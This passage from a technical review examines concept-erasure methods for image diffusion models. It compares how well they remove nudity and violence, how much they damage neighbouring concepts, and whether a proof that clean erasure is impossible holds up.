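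| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% | 18.2 |
| EAP | 93.0% | −6.7% | −2.9% | 17.5 |
| SAFREE | 93.0% | −7.8% | −12.1% | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −9.2% | 18.0 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | −36.6% | 18.8 |
| RACE | 84.5% | −14.9% | −22.4% | 19.1 |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | −2.9% | 18.0 |
| FMN | 32.0% | −3.5% | −6.6% | 17.7 |

EraseDiff's perfect score for removal means little, because its pictures tended to have a generic figure in the middle regardless of the position specified in the prompt. SalUn and Scissorhands often produced the same background, such as a brick wall, for different prompts. AdvUnlearn frequently left out the first object in the prompt.

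FID did not fully reflect these losses. AdvUnlearn lost more than a third of its composition score and nearly two thirds of its score on the neutral rewrites, but its FID rose only from 17.9 to 18.5. A developer who checked only nudity and FID would have concluded that the erasure had gone well.

Most of the composition loss among the worst methods in the table comes from the methods themselves and isn't necessary to remove nudity. The four methods that lost the most composition all removed 100% of the nudity, but ResAlign-u removed just as much and lost only 2.8%. MACE and RACE removed less nudity than UCE and did far more damage to composition. Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that there is a consistent trade-off between removing nudity and preserving composition, but the table supports a weaker claim.

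A trade-off is easier to see on the neutral rewrites. Every method that removed more than 95% of the nudity lost at least 11% there, while UCE, EAP and Receler, which removed 93% to 95%, lost 2% to 4%. This boundary may not be firm, because the gap between Receler and RECE is only five prompts out of 200, and the original model's score on the rewrites was already low (0.273 out of 1).

### Damage near the target and far from it

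Composition tests use prompts unrelated to nudity, such as ones about bananas and dogs, so they work like a test with control concepts. Neutral rewrites keep the same people, poses and settings but no longer describe the people as naked, so they test concepts close to nudity. A method can pass one test and do badly on the other. ResAlign-s lost 5.7% on the composition tests and 41.4% on the neutral rewrites, while ACE lost nothing on the composition tests and 14.7% on the rewrites.

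Two erasure methods are called ACE. This comparison uses Anti-Editing Concept Erasure, by Wang and colleagues, and its design may explain the result. They wanted to keep the target from appearing when someone edits an existing picture with a prompt that doesn't name it. ESD's protection depends on the prompt naming the target, so they also slightly shifted the model's no-prompt prediction towards the target. Guidance subtracts that prediction, so every picture now moves away from the target.

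Let d be the target's contribution, and suppose the prediction without a prompt moves by η·d. At a guidance scale of ω, the final prediction for any other prompt then shifts by −(ω − 1)·η·d. In the example above, d is 3, so with η = 0.1 and ω = 7.5 the shift is −6.5 × 0.3 = −1.95, whether the user asks for a man or a banana. This push away from nudity probably has little effect on a banana but more on a man, because "a man" shares much of its content with "a naked man". Wang and colleagues found that this step harmed related concepts, and they added two corrections. One subtracts the contribution of a randomly chosen related concept from the shift, and the other trains the model to keep its old predictions for such concepts. The loss on the neutral rewrites suggests that the corrections don't fully work for nudity, although the comparison didn't test this explanation.

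Although ACE's overall composition score didn't change, its score for textures rose by 9.1% and its score for shapes by 5.8%, while its score for positions in the picture fell by 31.2%, from 0.117 to 0.080. The original model was already bad at positions, so a small absolute change looks large as a percentage.

Erasing nudity can leave a model able to draw single objects but worse at drawing two together. This may explain why the results above seem to conflict with *Fantastic Targets*, which found that erasure mainly harms concepts close to the target. *Fantastic Targets* requested only one object at a time, and when it erased nudity with an empty prompt as the replacement, its 25 objects were hardly affected, apart from the fragile oboe and bell cote. Komaei Koma and colleagues measured both abilities in a second test, GenEval, which they ran on twelve of the methods. After ESD, the single-object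 score fell by only 2.4%, but the two-object score fell by 31.7%. After UCE, the single-object score didn't fall at all, but the two-object score fell by 23.7%.

### Similar objects, narrower concepts and pairs

Nudity has few obvious neighbouring concepts that a classifier can identify, which is one reason researchers often study animals instead. Amara and colleagues built EraseBench, a test that covers more than 100 concepts. Its results for paired words such as "sun" and "moon" appear above. The table adds results for the other relations, measured as the percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognised the concept that should have survived the erasure.

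| Method | Similar objects (cat erased, tiger requested) | Similar artists (Van Gogh erased, Cézanne requested) | Subsets (goldfish erased, guppy requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 85.0 | 69.0 | 92.1 |
| MACE | 66.4 | 49.2 | 66.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3 | 27.4 | 60.1 |
| Receler | 65.4 | 22.8 | 36.7 |

UCE kept similar objects almost intact, at 82.7%, but CLIP still recognised the erased object in 41.8% of UCE's pictures, compared with 8.1% for Receler. When eleven participants compared UCE's pictures of concepts it should have preserved with the original model's, they generally preferred the original model's, which they judged to have fewer distortions.

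EraseBench also includes explicit concepts, a mixed group that covers sexual, cultural and other sensitive content. For these, Amara and colleagues report the harmonic mean of how often the target disappears, how often its synonyms disappear, and how often related concepts survive. This score is low if any of the three rates is low. On ordinary similar objects, for example, UCE's rates are 58.2%, 31.7% and 82.7%, and its score is 49.3.

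On explicit concepts, UCE, AdvUnlearn and Receler scored 63 to 68 for similar objects, 56 to 63 for subsets and 71 to 76 for pairs. The differences between methods are small. A combined score of 63 could mean that a method left much of the target in place or that it damaged neighbouring concepts, and a developer would respond to those two problems in opposite ways.

Developers can try to limit the damage by specifying related concepts for the erasure method to protect. Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the protected list one by one. Pictures of these animals improved but stayed below their original quality, and the more of them the researchers protected, the more the model regained its ability to generate cats. Protecting houses and boats did not improve the pictures of tigers. If nudity behaves in the same way, a developer who protects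 statues, swimmers and anatomy plates should expect some nudity to return.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods on everyday objects with a size, a colour and a material, such as "a small red metallic chair". The 5,056 prompts covered 79 objects, with 64 descriptions of each. CLIP recognised the concepts that should survive in 92% of pictures before erasure and in 53% to 67% afterwards. The losses were greatest for the concepts most similar to the target. Erasing "blue couch" also prevented the models from drawing a blue chair.

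Broad categories were the hardest to erase. After Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", the models still drew cars and bicycles. For eight of their eleven broad categories, prompts for narrower members produced something from the erased category in more than 80% of pictures. Erasing "car" and similar words one after another worked better than erasing them all at once. Nudity is also a broad category that covers many kinds of picture, and a model may still be able to draw some of them after "nudity" is erased.

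The study also found that descriptions moved from the erased object to its neighbour. When a model could no longer draw the bench in "a wooden bench and a bird", it might draw a wooden bird. CLIP detected such misplaced attributes in 35% of the original model's pictures and in 52% to 61% of those made after erasure. The study excluded people, so it can't show whether removing a nude figure from a scene changes the clothed figure next to it. That would be worth testing, since a picture of a life-drawing class would include both.

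### Attempts to draw a finer line

SELECT uses a language model to list concepts in the target's category that exclude its defining property, as "wearing overalls" excludes nudity. It replaces the target with one of these concepts and, where the targets don't conflict with one another, adds others to the protected list. Zhang and colleagues filter the candidates with a second language model, which estimates how strongly each one evokes words associated with the target and how naturally it fits into sentences where the target usually appears.

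With SPEED as the erasure method, the target remained recognisable in 0.5% of pictures across nine objects, compared with 45.9% when the replacement was an empty prompt. Recognition of neighbours was about the same, at 92.5% and 91.4%. Protecting neighbours didn't bring the target back here, so the problem Amara and colleagues found with cats isn't inevitable. But a language model also chose the test neighbours. If its list overlapped with the protected one, the test partly measured concepts the method was set to preserve.

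Shi and colleagues take a different approach and repair the neighbours after removing the target. Their method, NLCE, finds the main directions of the target's word vectors and of its neighbours' word vectors, and then multiplies the keys and values by

P = (I − β·P_F) + γ·P_N·P_F

P_F keeps only what lies along the target's directions, and P_N does the same for the neighbours. The first part of the formula removes the target. The second adds back the portion of what was removed that also lies along the neighbours' directions.

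Suppose the target is (1, 0), its only neighbour is (0.6, 0.8), and β and γ are both 1. Removing the target alone turns the neighbour into (0, 0.8), and the neighbour's component along its original direction falls from 1 to 0.64. Adding the shared portion back restores that component to exactly 1, but it also changes the target from (0, 0) to (0.36, 0.48). This result mostly resembles the neighbour, which is a reasonable replacement, but 0.36 of the target's original direction has returned. NLCE therefore has two later stages that find the places in the picture that still respond to the target and set the activations there to zero.

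NLCE is designed to protect neighbouring concepts, but when it erased one dog breed, a classifier recognised the other breeds in about a fifth fewer pictures. Shi and colleagues scored the original model at 100% on these breeds. After NLCE erased the bluetick, the classifier recognised the bluetick in none of its pictures and the other breeds in 76% of theirs. UCE also erased the bluetick completely, but the other breeds fell to 57%. When NLCE erased the Chesapeake Bay retriever, the other breeds fell to 79%, and the classifier still recognised the retriever in 16% of its pictures.

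A third approach protects the broader concept to which the target belongs. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) noticed that Stable Diffusion became worse at drawing people in general as they erased more celebrities. Their method groups the targets under a parent, such as "person", and learns one change for the whole group. It adds a product of two small matrices, A·B, to a layer's weights W. B stays fixed, at right angles to the directions that matter for the parent, and training adjusts only A. This protects the parent the same way Ronchetti's edit to language models protects benign text.

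Tu and colleagues report a better balance than earlier methods when they erase celebrities, objects and pornographic content together. The restriction has the same drawback, though. If part of what makes a picture pornographic lies along the directions for "person", the edit can't remove that part.

None of these distinctions separates a nude photograph from a nude statue. To remove the photograph and keep the statue, a developer has to erase the combination of nudity and photographic realism while preserving each elsewhere. Nie and colleagues described the same problem using the example of a child and a glass of wine. The SAE-based method SAEParate can erase combinations of object and style, but its test on nudity separated women from men rather than photographs from sculptures.

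Methods that edit single words, such as UCE, face a further difficulty because the CLIP text encoder reads a prompt from left to right, so the vector for each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. In "a nude marble statue" and "a nude woman on a sofa", the word "nude" has the same vector, and UCE will change it in the same way in both. In "a marble statue of a nude", the vector is different, so whether the edited model can still generate a nude statue could depend on the order of the words in the prompt.

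### Violence

Violence is harder to erase than a named character because it covers scenes that look nothing alike. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows examples in which two recent methods removed bloodshed but left gunfights and riots.

They represent each broad concept by 16 directions instead of one. For every concept they wrote 400 pairs of prompts, with and without the target, generated four pictures for each prompt, and subtracted the CLIP vectors of the second kind from those of the first. A clustering algorithm sorted the differences into 16 groups, and training then found an artificial prompt p to match the average of each group. When a user's prompt is similar enough to one of these, the program adds a term to the usual guidance:

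ε(z_t) + α·(ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t)) − β·(ε(z_t, p) − ε(z_t))

This steers the picture towards the user's prompt c and away from p. If no p is similar enough, the model runs as usual.

The classifier Q16 rated 40.1% of the original model's pictures for I2P's violence prompts as inappropriate. The figure fell to 5.8% with this method, 6.2% with TRCE, 6.3% with ESD, 9.6% with SAFREE and 14.2% with RECE. ESD, an older method, did less well on I2P's "shocking" category, where it left 16.1% of pictures inappropriate, against 10.1% for this method. These figures reflect Q16's errors, including its tendency to miss unsafe content in an artistic style.

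The improvement may come with lower image quality. In a separate comparison, the new method's FID was 45.1, against 36.3 for SAFREE and 33.3 for ESD (lower is better). Cai and colleagues measured preservation with general scores such as FID and with tests on styles and cartoon characters, so their results provide little evidence about surgical scenes or photographs of war. Surgical scenes seem especially likely to be affected, because a prompt about an open wound could easily be similar to whichever of the 16 directions represents blood.

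Removing blood by name has the opposite weakness. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model with "blood" removed may still draw red stains when a prompt mentions a wound. Prompts written at a hospital would routinely mention wounds.

### Nudes in art and medicine

There is little direct evidence about statues, paintings and anatomy plates. The main nudity results in this section come from COCO scenes, common objects and the neutral rewrites. The rewrites are the closest of these to the target concept, but they test prompts that don't describe the man as naked, so they don't show whether a model can still produce the uncovered body a medical illustrator needs.

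Some methods are designed to remove artistic nudity too. One of Cai and colleagues' prompt pairs for the concept "sexual" describes a couple in a dressing room in a documentary style. One prompt includes an "artistic nude silhouette", and the other replaces it with "casual clothing". The difference between the two helps define what the generator steers away from, so if an artist's request for a nude silhouette fails, the method is working as designed. The single-latent method of He and colleagues, described earlier, also counts a naked statue in a museum as nudity.

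The dressed worker in SELECT raises the same question. If SELECT replaces nudity with a gardener in overalls, an erasure that works as intended should put clothes on Michelangelo's David, and a NudeNet evaluation would count that as a success. To detect the loss, an evaluator would have to prompt the model for the David, a breast examination leaflet and an anatomical illustration of the abdominal muscles, then check whether each image still shows what its user needs to see.

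## The argument that clean erasure is impossible

Damage to neighbours varied so widely between the methods in the last section that much of it was plainly avoidable. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that no method can avoid all of it. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who developed ACE.) They offer a proof that when a target and its neighbours overlap inside the model, any erasure that reliably removes the target must also disturb the neighbours, and that the minimum disturbance rises in proportion to the overlap.

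### From overlapping regions to a bound

The argument concerns one layer of the denoiser at one denoising step. Wang and colleagues use a cross-attention layer in the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.4, at step 25 of 50. They average the layer's activation over all positions in the image, so each prompt p gives one list of numbers, Φ(p).

1. A concept's activation region is the set of activations Φ(p) for all prompts whose pictures contain the concept. Every prompt that makes the model draw a horse adds a point to the horse region.
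2. The researchers thicken each region by adding everything within a distance ρ of it. The overlap coefficient κ is the share of the target's thickened region that also belongs to the thickened region of some other concept.
3. They assume that generation is smooth. If an activation moves by a distance d, the probability that the picture contains a given concept changes by at most L·d, where L is a constant.
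4. An erasure is ε-robust if no prompt draws the target with a probability above ε. A prompt that always drew the target must therefore lose at least 1 − ε of that probability, so its activation must move by at least (1 − ε)/L. The researchers also assume that every prompt whose activation lies in the target's region moves by at least some minimum distance Δ.
5. A share κ of the target's region also belongs to other concepts, so benign prompts there move too. If γ is the average distance that the edit moves the activations for benign prompts, then

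γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples because nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with so many dimensions. They run the same 50 prompts for each concept, changing only the concept's name. They start with ten plausible neighbours and keep those whose average activation is close to the target's. The estimate is the share of the target's activations that lie within a distance ρ of at least one neighbour's activation, where ρ is the median distance between two of the target's activations.

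The estimates are 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles. The number of neighbours matters little, since horses have seven and castles have six, and one neighbour, the mare, accounts for 0.78 of the 0.81 for horses.

To estimate L, the researchers changed prompts in four ways, from swapping in a synonym to swapping in an unrelated concept. Across all pairs of prompts, the probability changed by at most about 0.174 per unit of activation movement. If a developer accepts a 5% chance that the target appears (ε = 0.05), activations in the target's region must move by at least 0.95/0.174 ≈ 5.5. Benign activations must move by an average of at least 4.9 when the target is dogs and 1.5 when it is castles. Perfect erasure with no disturbance is impossible whenever κ is above zero.

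### Leakage as the price of a gentle edit

The same inequality can be solved for ε:

ε ≥ 1 − Lγ/κ

If a developer allows benign activations to move by only 2 on average, ε for dogs is at least 1 − 0.174 × 2/0.89 ≈ 0.61, so some prompt must still produce a dog at least 61% of the time. For castles, the lower bound is negative, so it does not rule out complete erasure.

Prompts can still produce an erased concept without naming it. Wang and colleagues collected words that often accompany each target in web captions, such as "jockey" and "saddle" for horses, and wrote prompts that used those words but not the target's name. The original model drew a horse for 75.5% of the horse prompts. After erasure with ESD, the model still drew one for 33.5%, although ESD had removed horses from 80% of the pictures generated from prompts that named them.

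This kind of leakage occurs because the model has learned the target together with its usual surroundings. An edit that changes only the response to the word "horse" leaves the association between racetracks and horses intact. To break that association, an edit has to reach further into the model, where it is more likely to affect images of donkeys and zebras. Similarly, some I2P prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it.

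### Thirteen methods and five concepts

Wang and colleagues tested this trade-off with thirteen erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each target, they generated pictures from prompts that named the target, a neighbour or an unrelated control, or that described the target's context. CLIP gave each picture one of 65 labels. The table shows percentages for eight of the methods, averaged over the five targets. "Neighbours kept" is the rate at which CLIP recognised neighbours after erasure, relative to the original model.

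| Method | Target removed | Target leaked | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.0 | 58.7 | 100.0 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 20.9 | 80.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 8.4 | 64.7 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

No method averaged above 90% on removal and above 80% on neighbours. TRUST (94.2% and 76.4%) and CPE (99.6% and 71.9%), which both try to protect other concepts, came closest. Controls stayed above 85% for every method except STEREO, so most of the damage was close to the target. (STEREO's separate results for the five targets average 98.5% removal, slightly below the published 99.8%, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

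Much of the damage was still avoidable, because SLD removed the target concept about as often as STEREO, but leaked less and kept three times as many neighbouring concepts.

Two methods also succeeded with castles, which the averages don't show. SEOT removed 98% and kept 98.2% of neighbours, while AdvUnlearn removed 100% and kept 83.1%. When the researchers tried four of the methods on five more targets, ESD did similarly well with snakes, removing 97.9% and keeping 81.3%. Castles and snakes have the lowest overlap of the ten targets, at 0.27 and 0.37. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest estimating κ before an erasure to predict how clean it can be.

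The link between overlap and damage is less consistent within individual methods. STEREO follows the predicted order exactly, keeping 32.0% of neighbours for castles, 27.6% for cats, 14.7% for horses, 13.8% for bears and 1.8% for dogs. But ESD kept the most neighbours, 93.5%, for dogs, the target with the most overlap. For the five additional targets, the average share kept across the four methods fell in the predicted order, but only from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

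### The text encoder and the denoiser

Wang and colleagues also used ESD to erase three concepts from two newer models. One of them, FLUX, has no usable κ because it lacks a separate cross-attention layer to measure, and a substitute measure of overlap was near 1 even for airplanes and teapots.

| Model and target | κ | Target removed | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, cat | 0.65 | 99% | 90.9% |
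| SDXL, castle | 0.72 | 91% | 85.0% |
| SDXL, dog | 0.92 | 77% | 77.1% |
| FLUX, cat | – | 83% | 37.8% |
| FLUX, castle | – | 85% | 40.5% |
| FLUX, dog | – | 78% | 35.6% |

On SDXL, more overlap again went with more damage. But cats and castles both passed the 90% and 80% marks, despite having far more overlap than the two targets that passed on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The thirteen methods' failure on the older model is therefore weak evidence for a general limit at those marks, although the SDXL results don't include leakage.

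On FLUX, erasure badly damaged neighbouring concepts, while controls stayed above 95%. Yet when the researchers applied their estimator to T5, FLUX's text encoder, they measured no overlap for any of the five main targets at any of four layers. Erasure can evidently damage neighbours even when the text encoder represents the concepts separately. That result depends on a distance cutoff, though. T5 placed "puppy" nearest to "dog" and "palace" nearest to "castle", but at 1.6 to 3 times the cutoff for counting as neighbours.

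SDXL showed the reverse pattern. Nine of ten concepts had an overlap of 1 in its CLIP text encoder, while only horses, cars and dogs had any overlap in its denoiser. Wang and colleagues sensibly treat these comparisons as descriptive. They used different ESD settings for each model, so FLUX's greater losses may come partly from a rougher edit.

### When the neighbour is part of the target

All five neighbours of "dog" in this study are dogs: puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. A model that can't draw any dog can't draw a beagle, whatever the geometry of its activations. The neighbours of "horse" include mares, stallions and foals as well as donkeys and zebras. "Sunglasses" had an overlap of 0.99, and one of its neighbours was "shades", a synonym.

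Saha and colleagues score such cases the opposite way, counting erasure as failed if a model has lost "vehicle" but still draws cars. By that standard, STEREO's near-total loss of labradors and beagles would be an excellent result. Wang and colleagues' classifier hides the conflict because it gives each picture only one label, so a picture labelled "labrador" doesn't count as a dog.

Tests give a better idea of what is possible when the neighbours are separate from the target. Shi and colleagues erased the alpine sea holly, a species of flower. The classifier then recognised it in none of the pictures, while other flowers kept 82.1% of their accuracy, which passes both marks. The method narrowly missed with camellias (88% removed, 84.2% kept) and did less well on dog breeds, as described earlier.

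In *Semantic Surgery*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) erased ten everyday classes, one at a time. A detector still found the erased class in 1.5% of pictures from plain requests and 2.0% of those from paraphrases, and accuracy on the other nine classes fell only from 87.3% to 85.6%. Most of those nine are unlike the erased class, but some are similar. Erasing cats left average accuracy on the other nine, including dogs, unchanged at 86%. Erasing automobiles reduced it from 87.6% to 79.8%, perhaps because the other nine include trucks.

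### Must an edit move every prompt in the region?

The proof assumes that an edit moves every prompt whose activation lies in the target's region. Some of these prompts are benign, so the premise already contains much of the conclusion. The definition of ε-robustness doesn't require an edit to move all of them. For example, a donkey prompt that never produces a horse can stay unchanged, because it is harmless before the edit.

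The smoothness assumption seems to offer a way to justify the premise, because it applies to any pair of prompts. If a donkey prompt and a horse prompt have the same activation, they must produce a horse with the same probability. The donkey prompt then produces horses too, so changing it is part of the erasure. With L = 0.174, a prompt that always produces a horse and one that never does must have activations at least 1/0.174 ≈ 5.7 apart. Under this assumption, two regions can share a point only if the same picture can contain both concepts, as a picture of a labrador contains a dog.

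The regions for distinct animals can therefore overlap only after the researchers thicken them. The proof extends the minimum displacement to the thickened regions, arguing from continuity that nearby activations should move by similar amounts. But the minimum can shrink with distance, and an edit can affect two prompts differently even when their activations are close.

Wang and colleagues' measurements support the premise. They erased horses with six methods, and all six moved the activations for neighbours further than those for controls. With TRUST, for example, the average distances were 15.8 for horses, 8.8 for neighbours and 3.1 for controls. This shows that existing methods disturb neighbours, but not that every possible method must.

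### A share of the target and a share of benign prompts

κ describes the target's region, whereas γ is an average over benign prompts. To connect them, an appendix adds an assumption that the researchers call mass-volume regularity: the probability that a benign prompt lands in the overlap is at least κ.

This doesn't follow even if activations are spread roughly evenly within each region, though they say it does. Suppose the target's region has a volume of 10, the overlap has a volume of 8, and the other concepts' regions have a combined volume of 1,000. Then κ is 0.8, but only 0.8% of evenly spread benign prompts land in the overlap.

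For dogs, the assumption conflicts with the study's own numbers. The definition of γ gives every benign concept equal weight. If the benign concepts are the other 64 labels in the test, five of them are neighbours, and the researchers report negligible overlap with the rest. Even if every prompt for a neighbour landed in the overlap, those prompts would make up 5/64, or about 8%, of benign prompts, compared with a κ of 89%. The minimum average displacement would fall from 4.9 to about 0.4.

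Averaging only over neighbours would raise the figure, but κ would still be the wrong measure. It is the share of the target that lies close to a neighbour, which can be very different from the share of the neighbour that lies close to the target. In the ten-concept comparison on SDXL, cars had an overlap of 0.68, while trucks, the only other vehicles in the set, had none.

Replacing κ with the share of benign prompts that fall in the overlap repairs the bound. If the displacement premise holds, perfect erasure with no disturbance is still impossible whenever that share is above zero. The disturbance could be very small, however, and someone would have to measure the share for each target.

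*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on this proof, by analysing how training behaves when a model has to forget particular examples. When the forgotten and retained examples are strongly coherent, updates that remove the first group also harm performance on the second, but stable updates that spare the retained examples exist when coherence is low.

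### Distance and damage

γ measures how far activations move, and a developer cares about the pictures. Smoothness sets a maximum on how much a picture can change when its activation moves by a given distance. It sets no minimum, so a large γ doesn't guarantee any visible damage. When ESD erased dogs, it moved the activations for neighbours by an average of 235.4 and kept 93.5% of those neighbours. STEREO moved them by 257.0, only slightly further, and kept 1.8%.

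Similarly, the leakage rate does not measure ε, because it is an average over 100 to 235 prompts, while ε is defined for the worst prompt. If one prompt still produces a dog every time, ε is 1 and the bound falls to zero, however low the average leakage. None of the thirteen methods is known to meet the theorem's condition for a small ε.

The most precise-looking test of the theorem depends on fitting L to the results. For each of five targets, Wang and colleagues calculated the L that would make the bound equal STEREO's displacement. The values all lay between 0.0032 and 0.0035, which they interpret as a sign that STEREO operates at the bound. But four of the targets have nearly the same κ, so this agreement mostly requires castles to be displaced about a third as much as the animals. The same calculation for the other four methods gave values that varied by 24% to 57%.

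When erasing cats, AdvUnlearn removed them completely, with no leakage, and moved the activations of neighbouring concepts by 110.5. STEREO leaked 7% and moved them by 234.2, so it can't be at the bound if the same L applies to every method. If each method had its own L, STEREO could still be at the bound, but then the bound could fit any result.

The fitted L is also about fifty times smaller than the 0.174 from the prompt experiment. The two come from different layers, and only the earlier measurement averaged over positions. Wang and colleagues add that L may differ between small regions of the activation space and the space as a whole, and leave a better estimate to future work.

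The same problem arises with castles, where STEREO destroyed about two thirds of the neighbours despite the low overlap. The researchers reply that the theorem gives the minimum damage, and that STEREO does far more than necessary because it suppresses a broad range of directions. This reply is good but hard to reconcile with the claim that STEREO operates at the bound.

### Information outside the measured layer

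The overlap changes as the model generates an image. For castles, κ is 0.77 at step 10, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely only on the ranking of concepts, which stays much the same. However, the theorem is supposed to hold at any step where its assumptions do. At step 10 castles overlap with their neighbours almost as much as cats do (0.81), yet two methods erased castles cleanly. A method may be able to act at a later step, once the concepts have separated, or in a layer where they are already separate.

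*RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) finds a direction for the target concept at every layer and step, and measures the share o of its squared length that lies along directions for the concepts to be kept. It then removes only a fraction 1 − o of this shared part, because removing all of it can weaken the erasure. Suppose the target's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the protected direction is (1, 0). Then o is 0.36, and the method removes 64% of the shared 0.6. Rescaled to length 1, the edit's direction is about (0.26, 0.97).

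When Wu and colleagues erased the cartoon dog Snoopy from a model, the share of pictures in which CLIP recognised him fell from 98.3% to 10.8%, while the share for Mickey Mouse stayed at 99.6%. Cartoon characters are probably easier to tell apart than dog breeds, but this is the kind of selective edit that Wang and colleagues themselves recommend.

Xiong and colleagues use information from outside the denoiser. Their method computes the cosine α between the encoded prompt and a direction for the target, then turns it into a score s = σ((α − β)/0.02), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β is a threshold. If β were 0.30, for example, an α of 0.36 would give a score of 0.95, and an α of 0.24 would give 0.05. The method leaves the prompt unchanged if the score is below 0.5, and otherwise subtracts s times the target's direction from the encoded prompt. A benign prompt can therefore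 pass through unchanged even if its activation in the middle of the denoiser would have been close to the target's.

Because surroundings can still bring the target back, the method can also run a detector on the finished picture and regenerate it with a stronger edit if the detector finds the target.

Overlap could still make this approach fail at the text encoder. Xiong and colleagues' guarantee assumes that prompts with and without the target have clearly separate values of α. "A photo of a labrador" may not be separable from "a photo of a dog", and Wang and colleagues found heavy overlap in SDXL's CLIP encoder.

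Wang and colleagues accept that one layer doesn't determine the picture, since later layers also receive information by other routes. They respond that L covers the whole network and absorbs these effects. But L can do this only when the activations at the measured layer differ. If two prompts have the same activation there and the rest of the network still produces pictures of different animals, the distance between the activations is zero, and no finite L can account for the difference in the pictures.

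### A guarantee that assumes independence

A year earlier, Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, had presented a theory with a more hopeful emphasis. Let C be 1 if a prompt contains the target and 0 otherwise, and let X be the picture. Their method, SCORE, trains the generator against a second network that tries to infer C from X. Training succeeds fully when the pictures have the same distribution in both cases:

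P(X | C = 1) = P(X | C = 0)

Fu and colleagues conclude that no rewording of the prompt can then recover the target, but this doesn't follow, because the condition concerns averages over prompts. Suppose one in ten prompts for a dog always draws a dog and the others never do, while one in ten prompts without a dog also draws one. The two sets of pictures can match exactly, but anyone who finds one of the working prompts gets a dog every time. In their tests, 2.3% of attempts to recover content erased by their method succeeded, compared with 18.5% and 25.7% for two rival methods. They concede that unusual paraphrases may still bring back traces of a concept.

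They also prove that combining an erased target with a second concept can't revive it, "provided concepts are disentangled", meaning that the second concept is independent of the target. A racetrack isn't independent of horses, so the guarantee doesn't cover the prompts that cause leakage.

Fu and colleagues agree with Wang and colleagues that some loss is unavoidable for entangled concepts. Fu and colleagues state that the minimum loss of quality rises with entanglement, which they define as the information about the target in pictures whose prompts don't name it. They only sketch the proof and don't specify how fast the loss rises, so their result can't predict the damage for a particular concept. The information limit in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* applies even when no activation occurs both with and without the concept, so some kinds of erasure cause loss even with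 zero overlap.

### Applying the argument to nudity and violence

Wang and colleagues tested only objects and say that harmful concepts remain untested. The method of measuring κ could be extended to nudity by comparing activations for nude figures with those for swimmers, marble statues and anatomy plates. The estimator detected overlap for sunglasses and eyes even though it averages over the whole picture, so it might also pick up a small area of uncovered skin.

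The harder step is deciding what counts as a neighbour. A nude statue is an example of the target if the target is uncovered skin in any medium, so losing it is part of the erasure. If the target is only nude photographs, the statue is a neighbour and losing it is damage. Wu and colleagues' nudity test didn't cover borderline cases like this. RASteer reduced NudeNet's detections on I2P from 612 to 13, but the six concepts it protected were a person, a dog, a car, a pizza, a train and a bench.

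A single κ could be misleading for violence because the target's region would combine scenes as different as gunfights and open wounds. Suppose wounds fill a fifth of that region and overlap completely with surgery, while nothing else in it overlaps with any benign concept. κ would be only 0.2, lower than for castles, but erasing violence could still remove every picture of surgery.

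## Filtering a concept out of training, or training it apart

The erasure methods in the last few sections start from a finished model and have to work with whatever features the target concept already shares with benign ones. A developer who controls training can instead filter the target out of the data so that the model never learns it, or train the model to represent it separately from benign concepts. If such changes prevent most of the damage to benign concepts, most of the limits on erasure come from how developers train models and not from the concepts themselves.

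### Image generators trained on filtered pictures

Stability AI filtered adult content out of the web images it used to train Stable Diffusion 2, released in late 2022. The team that assembled the I2P prompts compared this model with version 1.4. They counted an image as inappropriate if the NudeNet classifier detected exposed genitals or the Q16 classifier detected disturbing content in general.

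| Prompts | Inappropriate pictures, version 1.4 | Inappropriate pictures, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Body" with a nationality, such as "Japanese body" | 36% | 12% |
| I2P, sexual | 35% | 29% |
| I2P, all seven categories | 39% | 40% |

The filter clearly reduced nudity on the "body" prompts, but the share of images flagged for I2P's sexual prompts fell by only six percentage points. Q16 can flag those images for reasons other than nudity, which may hide part of the improvement. The total for all seven categories didn't improve, which we would expect because the filter targeted only adult content.

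The filter also removed many harmless pictures. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), it "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Pictures of buildings, landscapes and wildlife improved. The filter came from LAION, which collected the pictures. Leu and colleagues audited a LAION classifier and found that it wrongly flagged far more women than men. If Stability AI used that classifier, most of the people it removed by mistake were probably women.

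Within weeks the company loosened the filter, trained the model further and released it as version 2.1, which it said was better at anatomy and hands. This suggests the missing pictures were part of the problem, although the extra training may have helped too. The differences between versions 1 and 2 are harder to attribute to the filter, because version 2 also had a new text encoder.

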